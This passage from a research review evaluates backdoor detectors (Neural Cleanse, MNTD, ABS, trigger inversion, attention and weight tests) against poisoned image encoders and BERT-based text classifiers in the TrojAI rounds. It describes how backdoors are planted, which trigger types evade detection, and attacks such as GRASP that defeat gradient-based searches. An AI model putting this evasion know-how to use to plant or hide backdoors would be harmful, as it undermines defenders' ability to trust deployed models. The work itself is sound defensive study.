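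The backdoor's location in the encoder may not have caused these misses either. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on hundreds of ordinary supervised networks, half of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was only 0.54 for small patch triggers and 0.57 for faint overlays, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 on MNIST. The clean networks were 98% accurate on MNIST but only 61% accurate on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy can make a real trigger harder to detect, which may also have affected the SVHN and STL10 classifiers of Jia and colleagues, whose accuracies were 69% and 76%.

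Isolating the effect of the backdoor's location requires scanning a second classifier with a clean encoder and a poisoned head, keeping the task and the trigger the same. Jia and colleagues did not do this. Shen and colleagues came closer by scanning classifiers with both kinds of backdoor on the same two tasks, and Neural Cleanse flagged only those with poisoned heads. This suggests that location matters, but they scanned only two models of each kind.

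### How MNTD learns to recognise a backdoored model

To give MNTD's meta-classifier its examples, the defender first trains the clean shadow models on a small labelled dataset, each from a different random start. For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws a random mask $m$, pattern $t$, transparency $\alpha$ and target class $y_t$, and alters a random share of the training examples:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t$$

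A mask that covers a few pixels, with $\alpha = 0$, gives an opaque patch, while one that covers the whole image, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.95, gives a faint overlay. Xu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 5% and 50% in their experiments. They call this procedure jumbo learning and use it to stop the meta-classifier from specialising in one trigger.

The defender then chooses $k$ query inputs $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ and runs each shadow model $f_i$ on all of them. Joining the outputs end to end gives one vector per model:

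$$R_i(X) = \big[f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f_i(x_k)\big]$$

With $c$ classes, the vector has $ck$ entries. The meta-classifier is a small two-layer network with parameters $\theta$ that turns this vector into a score. If $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a clean one, training solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,X} \sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(R_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The minimisation also runs over $X$, so training adjusts the queries as well as the meta-classifier. The queries begin as random noise, and gradient descent changes them until the two groups of shadow models respond differently. Without this tuning the outputs would contain little information, because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Tuning requires gradients through the shadow models, which the defender owns. To judge a suspect model, the defender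 needs only its outputs on the finished queries.

MNTD can still work when the shadow models differ somewhat from the suspect models. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' clean shadow models had an accuracy of only 39%, compared with 61% for the clean suspect models, because the defender had much less data. MNTD still reached an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for overlays. But both sets of models learned the same task from labelled images.

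### MNTD on BadEncoder's classifiers and encoders

Jia and colleagues applied MNTD first to downstream classifiers and then to encoders. For the first test, they trained ten STL10 classifiers on a clean encoder and ten on a backdoored one. They trained 50 meta-classifiers on 200 clean shadow classifiers and 200 backdoored ones, which had random triggers of 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 pixels. The meta-classifiers' accuracy on the 20 STL10 classifiers averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.00.

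Each of the 50 meta-classifiers almost certainly gave all 20 suspect models the same label, since each was right exactly ten times. Jia and colleagues describe the result as random guessing, but random guessing would have made accuracy vary between meta-classifiers, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

The probable cause is that the shadow classifiers were trained differently from the suspects. Both had the same architecture, an encoder followed by a head, but Jia and colleagues trained the shadow classifiers on the labelled STL10 images, apparently from end to end. Each suspect's encoder was trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then frozen while the head was trained. Models trained in these two ways can give quite different outputs on the same queries, whether or not they contain a backdoor. If that difference was larger than the difference between clean and backdoored models, the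 meta-classifier would have placed all 20 suspects on the same side of its threshold.

Jia and colleagues suspect another cause, that their attack does not interfere with the training of the downstream classifier. The backdoored shadow models all came from poisoned labels, so the meta-classifier had no examples of a backdoor inherited from an encoder. This may have contributed, but it does not explain why clean and backdoored suspects received the same verdict in all 50 trials. Xu and colleagues also found that MNTD could detect kinds of attack absent from its training. A useful control would have been to test MNTD on classifiers whose heads were trained with poisoned labels on the clean encoder. If MNTD had missed them too, the mismatch in training would have been the main problem.

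Accuracy was also a poor measure because it depends on the threshold. If all 20 classifiers had scored above the threshold, but every backdoored one had scored higher than every clean one, the accuracy would still have been 0.50, while the AUC would have been 1. Jia and colleagues do not report the AUC. Their 20 classifiers were also built on only two encoders, one clean and one altered, so they were much less varied than 20 independent cases.

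For the second test, Jia and colleagues applied MNTD directly to the encoders. They gave the defender 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained 200 shadow encoders on them, and used the BadEncoder attack to make a backdoored copy of each. The meta-classifier took each encoder's feature vectors for the tuned queries as input. The test set was three clean encoders and three backdoored ones. Across 50 meta-classifiers, accuracy averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

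This time the backdoored shadow models did contain the right attack, yet MNTD did little better than chance. Jia and colleagues point out that with only six suspect encoders, a meta-classifier's accuracy can take seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of about 0.17. Random guessing would give an accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Training 50 meta-classifiers averages out the randomness in their training, but the test still covers only six encoders.

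MNTD also loses an advantage when it moves from classifiers to encoders, because an encoder's features do not correspond across shadow models. The third output of a ten-class classifier refers to the same class in every shadow model, whereas contrastive training from a different random start can arrange an encoder's features differently while keeping the same similarities between images. Comparing the similarities between feature vectors would avoid this problem, but in this test the meta-classifier received the vectors themselves.

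Training shadow models that better match the suspects would take a lot of computing time. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, say that making one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours. At that rate, the 2,048 backdoored shadow models that Xu and colleagues used would take more than 11 years on one machine. However, Xu and colleagues got good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only 128 clean and 128 backdoored models. Making 128 backdoored encoders would take about 256 days on one machine, which is too slow for most users but possible for an organisation with many machines. Jia and colleagues used 200 models of each kind and acknowledge that more might have improved their results.

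### ABS and the missing target class

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) looks for backdoors in individual neurons. It runs the classifier on a few clean images and varies the activation of one neuron at a time. If raising a neuron's activation pushes images from different classes towards the same output class, ABS flags the neuron. It then searches for a trigger that activates this neuron and measures how often the trigger sends clean images to the suspected class. This share is called REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger. Feng and colleagues counted a REASR above 0.88 as a detection in their tests.

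Unlike the anomaly index, this score does not depend on how much the trigger sizes vary across the clean classes.

Feng and colleagues altered an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used an SVHN image of the digit one as the reference. They trained three downstream classifiers on this encoder and scanned them with both detectors.

| Task | Includes the digit one? | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse index | ABS score |
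|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Yes | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.18 (flagged) | 1.00 (flagged) |
| STL10 | No | 0.76 | Not measured | 1.23 (passed) | 0.44 (passed) |
| GTSRB | No | 0.82 | Not measured | 1.49 (passed) | 0.36 (passed) |

Both detectors flagged the SVHN classifier and passed the other two. Feng and colleagues conclude that to check an encoder by scanning downstream classifiers, a defender must know the attacker's target task and have labelled data for it. Because an encoder may serve many tasks, they developed DECREE, a detector that scans the encoder directly.

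Their conclusion holds for someone checking an encoder, but it is less clear that the detectors were wrong about the STL10 and GTSRB classifiers. The attacker's chosen output is the digit one, which neither task includes, so neither classifier can produce it and there is no attack success rate to report. The detectors failed to reveal that the encoder had been altered, but they did not miss a measured backdoor in either classifier.

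These two classifiers may still be unsafe. Feng and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between an encoder's features for different CIFAR-10 images with the trigger. It was 0.99 for a backdoored encoder and 0.29 for a clean one. A head that receives nearly identical features will usually give the same label, so an STL10 classifier built on such an encoder might assign most images with the trigger to one arbitrary class. This is consistent with the truck experiment of Jia and colleagues, in which the attack largely missed the target class when the head misclassified the reference image.

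An attacker could use such an accidental target class to cause errors, even without having chosen it. A researcher can check for one by adding the trigger to some test images and counting the predicted labels, but Feng and colleagues do not report these counts. If most of the images received the same label, both detectors missed a working backdoor, whereas passing the classifiers was reasonable if the predictions were spread over many classes.

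### Opposite verdicts on SVHN

Jia et al. and Feng et al. each scanned an SVHN classifier built on an altered CIFAR-10 encoder, with the digit one as the target class. Feng et al. used the published BadEncoder code and the same target images as Jia et al. Both groups trained the head for 500 epochs. The classifiers were each about 69% accurate, and the attacks each succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the index was 1.340 in one experiment and 2.18 in the other.

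With only ten classes, small changes can produce a difference this large, because the index shrinks when the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the norms grows. The first scan below has the norms from the earlier worked example, and the second has slightly different ones:

| Scan | Norms of the ten classes | Median | MAD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33, 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 60 | 49 | 5 | 2.16 |
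| Second | 33, 38, 41, 43, 48, 50, 55, 57, 58, 60 | 49 | 8 | 1.35 |

The smallest norm and the median are the same in both scans, and no norm differs by more than three pixels. But the norms in the second scan are more spread out, so the index falls from 2.16 to 1.35 and the model passes. These invented numbers show that the two real results could differ this much even if the backdoor was equally strong in both classifiers. A different random start for the encoder, the head or the trigger search could change the norms slightly.

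A second experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that chance may not be the whole explanation. To measure running times, they scanned SVHN classifiers built on ten backdoored encoders, using ResNet18 and the larger ResNet34. Neural Cleanse missed only one model, a ResNet34, and ABS missed none. It is unclear whether there were ten encoders in total or ten of each architecture, so Neural Cleanse detected either 9 out of 10 or 19 out of 20. If its true detection rate is 90% to 95%, a miss like the one Jia and colleagues observed should happen once in every 10 to 20 attempts, which is unusual but not implausible.

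Differences in settings could also matter. Jia and colleagues used the official Neural Cleanse code and the test images, whereas Feng and colleagues describe their settings in less detail. Feng and colleagues also kept only encoders whose attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, so their detection rate applies only to strong backdoors. That filter cannot explain the disagreement, because Jia and colleagues' SVHN attack succeeded 99.14% of the time and would have passed it.

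Another possibility is that Neural Cleanse often flags SVHN classifiers whether or not they have a backdoor. The digit one is the most common class in SVHN, and even with a clean encoder, the classifier of Jia and colleagues assigned 37.53% of images with the white square to it. If this class is easy to reach, its recovered trigger will be small in a clean classifier too. All the SVHN classifiers in the running-time experiment had a backdoor, so a detector that flagged every SVHN model would have been right every time. But the digit one was also the most common class in the classifier that Jia and colleagues scanned, and Neural Cleanse did not flag it, so this advantage alone does not guarantee a detection.

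Scanning a few dozen clean SVHN classifiers with the same settings would show how often this happens. Comparing them with backdoored classifiers would need care, because inserting the backdoor into the encoder raised the SVHN accuracy of Jia and colleagues' classifier from 58.50% to 69.32%. They suspect the additional training gave the encoder better features for these noisy images. The clean and backdoored classifiers would therefore differ in how well they separate the digits, which also affects the norms.

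For now, the running-time experiment is the best evidence that Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor inherited from an encoder when the task includes the target class. The single miss on SVHN is not enough to support Jia and colleagues' general conclusion that Neural Cleanse cannot detect their attack. The repeated detections don't show that the method is reliable either, because they all involve one task and have no accompanying false positive rate.

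### Backbones adapted by visual prompts

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three detectors on a related attack. The victim downloads a pre-trained network, called a backbone, and keeps it frozen. To adapt it to a new task, the victim trains a visual prompt, the same kind of pixel border that Huang and colleagues used. Instead of a trained head, a fixed rule maps some of the backbone's original classes to the new task's classes.

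In this release-phase attack, the attacker alters the backbone before the victim downloads it. The backdoor works only when the image contains both the trigger, a 10 × 10 pixel white square in a 224 × 224 image, and a prompt trained for the new task. Yang and colleagues tested a targeted version, which assigns images to one class, and an untargeted version, which assigns each image to the next class in the list.

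All the backbones in the detection tests were trained with supervision. ResNet18 and ResNet50 were trained on labelled ImageNet images, as was BiT-M, a ResNet50 first trained on a larger labelled dataset. Yang and colleagues leave CLIP's image encoder, which they describe as self-supervised, to future work. The results therefore show how the detectors handle a backdoor in a frozen network, but are only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders.

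The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. For MNTD, it shows the percentage of 50 meta-classifiers that judged the model to be backdoored.

| Backbone | Attack | Neural Cleanse index | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Targeted | 1.13 | Missed | 2% |
| ResNet50 | Targeted | 1.37 | Missed | 2% |
| BiT-M | Targeted | 1.03 | Missed | 98% |
| ResNet18 | Untargeted | 1.28 | Missed | 6% |
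| ResNet50 | Untargeted | 1.37 | Missed | 40% |
| BiT-M | Untargeted | 1.45 | Missed | 100% |

Neural Cleanse and ABS missed all six backdoors. The three untargeted backdoors were not a fair test of Neural Cleanse, because the untargeted attack moves images to all ten classes instead of a single target class. The three targeted misses are more serious. Those attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time with a trigger that covered only 0.2% of the image. The prompted models were also 86% to 93% accurate on clean images, so low accuracy is a less likely explanation than it was for the SVHN and STL10 classifiers.

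Yang and colleagues argue that most defences fail because the backdoor stays inactive unless both the prompt and the trigger are present. This may explain why methods that try to repair the backbone alone have difficulty. It does not explain the detection results, because Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on the backbone with its trained prompt, so the detectors only had to find the trigger.

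The MNTD scores vary more with the backbone than with the attack. Almost all the meta-classifiers flagged both BiT-M models, and almost none flagged either ResNet18 model. BiT-M may make this backdoor easier to recognise, or the meta-classifiers may be reacting to some ordinary difference between BiT-M and the shadow models. Yang and colleagues give no scores for clean prompted models, so it is unclear whether the 98% and 100% scores are successful detections or what MNTD would give any classifier built on BiT-M. In the prompt-learning tests of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the shadow models were prompts for the same backbone as the suspects, and MNTD separated clean from backdoored prompts almost perfectly.

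### Newer attacks on self-supervised encoders

Two more recent attacks do target self-supervised encoders. *DSBA* (2026) uses a trigger that changes from image to image, and Neural Cleanse gave an index below 2 for every downstream classifier in the paper's tests. *HPE* (2026) attacks federated learning, in which many participants train one encoder together without sharing their data. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect this backdoor in downstream classifiers, even when its search used up to 15% of the training data.

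Both works introduce an attack, as do *BadEncoder* and *BADBONE*, and an attack looks stronger when detectors miss it. Researchers presenting an attack therefore have little reason to adapt a detector to a new kind of model or to retrain its shadow models more carefully. Their results show that the standard version of a detector fails, which matters to users who would run it unchanged, but they don't show how well an adapted version would work.

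*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adapts MMBD, which measures how far an optimised input can raise a classifier's score for each class above its scores for all the others and flags a class with an unusually large margin. The adapted version also suppresses each class's ordinary features during the search. Both versions were tested on GTSRB classifiers built on CIFAR-10 encoders altered by DRUPE, an attack designed to make the encoder's features for triggered images resemble those for ordinary ones. The original MMBD detected 4% of the backdoors, and the adapted version detected 60%. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only five backdoored models, each scanned repeatedly.

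## Text classifiers built on BERT-type models in the TrojAI tests

The favourable result for Neural Cleanse on masked-image classifiers comes from tests on two models. In 2021, the TrojAI programme tested other detectors on hundreds of text classifiers at a time. In two of its rounds, the backdoor was almost certainly confined to a small head trained on top of a clean language model, so these rounds are a much larger test of downstream-phase attacks on a frozen encoder.

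### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team made 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half with backdoors, and organised them into rounds.

For each round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could study clean and backdoored models. It kept the test set on its own machines and ran each team's detector there without a network connection, which prevented people from inspecting the test models by hand. But teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and a team that kept the changes that raised its score would gradually fit its detector to the test set. NIST used the third set, the holdout, to check for this.

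The text triggers were single words or short phrases placed somewhere in the input. Common idioms were harder for a reader to notice than odd combinations of words, but a user was more likely to type one and set off the backdoor by accident.

Round 5, in March 2021, used sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a review is positive or negative. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) reports that the round used film reviews from IMDB, product reviews from Amazon, and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT. BERT learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words, GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Round 6, a month later, kept the same settings but cut the published training set from 1,656 models to 48.

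### Which part of the classifier contained the backdoor

For *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) adapted NIST's published code for round 5. They note in a footnote that the original version poisons only the classifier, not the BERT layers, which is the best direct evidence that the encoders stayed clean.

The file sizes in the programme's final report support this. The 2,664 models of round 5 take up 35.2 gigabytes, or about 13 megabytes each, and the 1,008 models of round 6 average 19 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, a file has room for about 3 million parameters in round 5 and 5 million in round 6. DistilBERT, the smallest of the three language models, has about 66 million. The files can therefore contain only the heads, and running one required attaching it to a separate copy of the language model. Both rounds used downstream-phase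 attacks.

These heads were much bigger than a linear probe, which needs only about 1,500 weights to sort texts into two classes from BERT's 768 features. A head with millions of parameters can learn to recognise a trigger from a combination of features that no linear head could separate, so the results may not carry over to linear probes.

In the later language rounds, training on the poisoned labels probably altered the encoder as well as the head. The models in these rounds average between 250 and 570 megabytes, enough to include a whole language model, and NIST would have had little reason to store an unchanged public encoder hundreds of times. These rounds are therefore better evidence about full fine-tuning.

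### Scores in the language rounds

Teams from Purdue University and Indiana University used trigger inversion in all five language rounds of 2021 and early 2022. The table gives each team's AUC, with cross-entropy in brackets. Named-entity recognition means labelling each word as, for example, a person or a place.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
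| 5, March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) |
| 6, April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) |
| 7, May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) |
| 8, September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) |
| 9, January 2022 | All three tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) |

NIST calculated the cross-entropy by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct verdict on each model. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69. Purdue's 0.26 in round 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 77% for the correct verdict. Indiana's detector ranked the models much better than chance, as its AUC shows, but its cross-entropy of 0.79 is worse than always answering 50%, so it must have given a high probability to some wrong verdicts.

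These scores are fairly precise because so many models were tested, far more than two scans could cover. If half of the 480 test models in round 6 had backdoors, a standard approximation puts the 95% margin of error on Purdue's AUC at about ±0.02. The rounds also included hundreds of clean classifiers built in the same way as the backdoored ones, which the masked-image experiment lacked.

### Searching for a trigger made of words

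Neural Cleanse's search works on images because it can change a pixel slightly and measure whether the loss falls. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, since a word is either in a sentence or not. A detector could test each of the 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words) in BERT's vocabulary, but these form about 930 million ordered pairs and 28 trillion ordered triples, far too many to test.

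The solution is to let the search use mixtures of tokens. A language model first converts each token $i$ into a vector $e_i$, its embedding. The detector inserts a weighted average of all $V$ embeddings:

$$\bar e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The detector keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the numbers $u_i$ to push clean sentences into a candidate target class $y_t$:

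$$\min_{u}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\; h(f(x\oplus \bar e))\big)$$

Here $x \oplus \bar e$ is the sentence with the mixture inserted. For a longer trigger, the detector inserts several mixtures. After the search, it replaces each mixture with the token with the largest weight and checks whether that real token also changes the classifier's output.

A blend of thousands of tokens can mislead a classifier even when none of them would do so alone. Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), one of Purdue's methods, addresses this through the temperature $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ concentrates the blend on a single token. For example, if three tokens have $u$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 0.2$ the first token has a weight of 0.993.

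DBS starts at a high temperature, which keeps the loss smooth, and lowers it as the search proceeds. A low temperature from the start would make the loss so uneven that the search would often get stuck on a real token that isn't the trigger. Reese and colleagues argue that the true trigger is a best solution at every temperature, so narrowing the search should not exclude it. The argument is weaker if some mixture of tokens works better than the trigger, because a search at a high temperature may then head towards the wrong tokens. In tests on 1,584 models from rounds 6 to 8 and 120 models with stealthier backdoors, DBS had higher detection accuracy than all four rival methods. Its largest margins over individual rivals ranged from 12% to 43%.

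PICCOLO, also from Purdue, searches over whole words. Language models split many words into several tokens, so a search over tokens can produce fragments that don't form a word. PICCOLO replaces the splitting step with matrix multiplications, so gradients can pass from the classifier's output back to probabilities for whole words.

It also doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, which is difficult when the trigger is a phrase of unknown length. It takes the most probable words from the search and tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. To do so, it examines how the language model's features change when a word is present and whether the head relies on that change. For a linear head, the test would roughly amount to asking whether

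$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot\big[f(x\oplus v) - f(x)\big]$$

is unusually large for some word $v$, where $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the head's rows for the target class and the true class. This suits a downstream-phase attack. A clean encoder registers the presence of many harmless words, but only a poisoned head gives one of them enough weight to reverse the verdict on a review.

Researchers at Purdue evaluated PICCOLO on 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored models. Most came from three TrojAI rounds, and the others had backdoors whose triggers vary from text to text. PICCOLO's AUC was about 0.9 throughout, and it ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index would not have worked in the sentiment rounds because it needs at least three classes.

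### Attention that shifts to the trigger

A transformer contains many attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others. (They have nothing to do with the classification head.) For a text of $n$ tokens, each attention head produces an $n \times n$ table of weights $A$, in which row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention. Lyu and colleagues say that a head focuses on token $t$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of all tokens give it their largest weight:

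$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j A_{ij} = t\big] > \alpha$$

The head must do this in a sufficient share of the test sentences. In backdoored BERT models, inserting the trigger often moved a head's focus from its usual token to the trigger. Some heads normally focus on punctuation or on BERT's special marker tokens. On IMDB reviews, at least one such head shifted its focus in 86% of the backdoored models and 1% of the clean ones. The gap was similar on three other collections of reviews.

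To test whether these heads cause the wrong predictions, Lyu and colleagues disabled every head that shifted. On IMDB, this raised accuracy on triggered reviews by about 31 percentage points. The attacks had succeeded about 97% of the time, so most triggered reviews still received the wrong label. Disabling heads also damages the model, and a badly damaged two-class model will be right about half the time by chance. The shifting heads probably contribute to the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't show that they are its main cause.

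The AttenTD detector is not given the trigger, so it has to search for it. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of clean sentences and keeps any word that reverses the model's prediction on 90% of them. It also builds phrases from the five words that most reduce the average probability of the correct label. It then inserts these candidates and flags the model if the focus of its attention heads shifts to one of them. On the four collections of reviews, AttenTD's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for a version of Neural Cleanse.

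The test gave AttenTD an important advantage, because the detector's 5,486 candidate triggers apparently came from the same published list of neutral words that Lyu and colleagues used to choose their word and phrase triggers. If an attacker used a rare name or a made-up word as the trigger, the detector would never try it.

AttenTD's attention test would add no information about a classifier head trained on a frozen encoder. Lyu and colleagues deliberately let the poisoned data change the BERT layers as well as the head, but in TrojAI's sentiment rounds the BERT layers stayed clean. Attention depends only on those layers and the input, so inserting a word shifts attention by exactly the same amount in a clean classifier and a backdoored one that share an encoder. AttenTD could still find words that reverse the classifier's prediction.

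### Detectors that use the classifier's outputs

*PerD* (García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) compares how clean and backdoored models respond when an otherwise unused token is added to each clean text. It trains only that token's embedding, so that the probability of the correct label falls by a small amount, intended to be between 1.5 and 2 percentage points in the TrojAI tests. The actual fall varies from text to text. PerD makes a histogram of the falls for each model and trains a random forest on the histograms of models known to be clean or backdoored.

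The method reached an AUC of 0.96 on 80 sentiment models that García Soto and colleagues made themselves, all with an older recurrent design. They then tried it on 60 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, 20 each of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. For each design, they trained the random forest on 16 models and tested it on two clean and two backdoored ones. NIST supplied only 40 example texts per model, so they added 1,000 film reviews to get smoother histograms.

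With the trained token, the AUCs on the test models were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The researchers then skipped the training and used a random embedding, which cut the running time by about 90% and removed the need for access to the model's weights. The AUCs rose to 0.75, 1 and 1.

Those scores are less impressive than they look because the test sets were, as García Soto and colleagues say, extremely small. With two clean and two backdoored models, random scores give a perfect AUC one time in six, and at least two perfect results in three attempts about 7% of the time. Cross-validation on the 16 training models gives a better idea of the method's accuracy. For DistilBERT, accuracy was 64.6%, but calling every model clean would have scored 62.5%, since ten of the 16 were clean. For ELECTRA, it was 76.4%, with an AUC of 0.90.

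A later detector, TABDet, pools models from different tasks to get more training examples. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) explains that TABDet inserts many candidate triggers and records the log-probability the model gives to the correct label. In a backdoored model, a few candidates make this value abnormally low. Sentiment, question-answering and named-entity models produce outputs of different shapes, so TABDet summarises the values with histograms and quantiles, which have the same length for every task. A small network then learns to separate clean models from backdoored ones across all three tasks. Unlike the attention test, TABDet can work when the encoder is clean, because a poisoned output head changes the output probabilities.

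### Which backdoors the detectors missed

Reese and colleagues also examined which properties of a model made it harder to classify as clean or backdoored. For each round, they took all teams' detectors that had performed reasonably well and compared their accuracy on different groups of models.

In round 6, the detectors did worse on models built on DistilBERT, and the final report gives no cause. They also did worse on heads that had trained for more epochs and on more accurate heads. This is a practical problem because a buyer would normally choose an accurate, fully trained classifier. It also differs from the image tests, in which Neural Cleanse performed poorly on inaccurate classifiers. One possible explanation is that longer training makes a head respond more narrowly to the exact trigger, which leaves fewer similar words to guide the search.

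In later rounds, detection accuracy depended heavily on the type of trigger. In round 8, the detectors correctly classified 91% of models with single-word triggers but only 77% of models with phrase triggers. In round 7, however, they correctly classified only 47% of models with one kind of word trigger, compared with 90% of all other models. In round 9, they did worst on named-entity models with phrase triggers, catching 32% of them, although their average AUC for the round was 0.88.

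An attacker who knew these figures could choose the type of trigger that detectors usually miss. The programme's AUCs apply to the mix of triggers that NIST selected, and the detection rate for a particular attack can be far lower. The 25 detectors in the round 9 analysis were also not independent, since 13 came from one team and probably shared weaknesses.

The choice of encoder affected detection more in some rounds than in others. In rounds 8 and 9, detectors did about equally well on every language model architecture. In a question-answering round in August 2023, they correctly classified 94% of the MobileBERT models but only 74% of the TinyRoBERTa models. The best-scoring team in the analysis of that round reached an AUC of 0.987, so trigger inversion and competing methods were still improving after 2021.

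### Reference models and overfitting

Rounds 5 and 6 are nearly a controlled test of how much a detector depends on labelled examples. Round 6 used the same tasks, language models and types of trigger as Round 5, but its training set was 97% smaller. Purdue's AUC stayed at 0.94, while Indiana's fell from 0.95 to 0.79, a drop about four times the margin of error for the lower score. The teams may have changed their methods between rounds, so the smaller training set may not explain the whole difference. Still, a detector can score 0.95 partly by learning features specific to one process for producing models.

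To measure such overfitting directly, the test team ran old detectors on models from other rounds, but only for three rounds of image classifiers, from August 2020 to February 2021. Several detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. One from the University of California San Diego and ARM scored well in the second of these rounds but badly on models from the first and third. Purdue's detectors, submitted jointly with Rutgers University, transferred more widely with each round, which suggests that exposure to more varied models helped.

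The test team also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round. Many detectors did better on the training set. Three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on it but poorly on the hidden models. That team's next version did worse on the training set but better on the hidden models, and it was the first to pass the round's target. Scores were not noticeably higher on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the test set.

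All three sets of models in a round came from the same process, so the holdout can reveal a detector that has memorised particular models, but not one that relies on how NIST makes them. NIST also selected the models it released. Round 5 left 15,464 models unused, some because they missed the accuracy requirement and others because the team had made more than it needed. The test team also tried to train the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead even a clean model, so that detectors would not mistake this weakness for a backdoor. Ordinary sentiment classifiers seldom receive this training, so they may cause more false alarms than NIST's clean models did. A statistical analysis of round 6 found a possible link between the settings for this training and the best detector's scores.

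Someone checking a classifier built on a public copy of BERT can rely less on NIST's models by training new reference models, which takes little compute if the encoder stays frozen. Purdue's result in round 6 suggests that a few dozen may be enough for trigger inversion. The user would still have to guess which kinds of trigger to include. TrojAI's text rounds used only inserted words and phrases as triggers, not changes to the style of a whole text.

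NIST also did not adapt its backdoors to the detectors, as an attacker who knew the detectors could. GRASP, an attack developed by Indiana's researchers, changes how the model's output varies around the trigger so that a gradient-based search no longer finds it, while the backdoor remains as effective as before.

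## Reading the weights of the final layer

Most of the detectors tested so far run the classifier on some input, whereas weight analysis examines only its parameters. Under linear probing, a downstream-phase attack can change only the head's matrix $W$ and its biases (one constant per class). For ten classes and 768 features, $W$ has only 7,680 entries, so a detector can check every parameter the attack could have changed.

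### Why the target class's row gains weight

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) proposed the simplest test of this kind. A trigger changes an image's features from $z = f(x)$ to $z + \delta$, and the target class's row of $W$ must then give a higher score than the true class's row. Because this must hold for images of every class, the target's row must give high scores to feature vectors of every kind, whereas an ordinary row needs to do so only for its own class.

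Training produces such a row through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let $y_i$ be 1 if an example has the label $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be the probability the classifier gives to class $i$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes class $i$'s row, $w_i$, by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,z$$

The factor $y_i - p_i$ is positive only for examples labeled $i$, so an ordinary row accumulates positive multiples of its own class's features and negative multiples of those of all other classes. The target class's row also accumulates positive multiples of the poisoned images' features, and these images come from every class.

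If none of the features can be negative, this affects the sum of the row. Each step changes that sum by

$$\sum_j \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\sum_j z_j$$

and the last factor is never below zero, so every poisoned example raises the sum of the target's row. The labels and the probabilities each add up to 1 over all classes, so the same step lowers the other rows' sums by the same total. Fields and colleagues observed both effects in speech-recognition networks, where the target's average weight rose and the averages of all the other classes fell.

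### Dixon's Q-test

To decide whether one row stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. With the $K$ row sums in ascending order, $r_1 \le \dots \le r_K$, the statistic is

$$Q = \frac{r_K - r_{K-1}}{r_K - r_1}$$

They calculate it from each row's average weight, which gives the same $Q$ because all rows have the same length.

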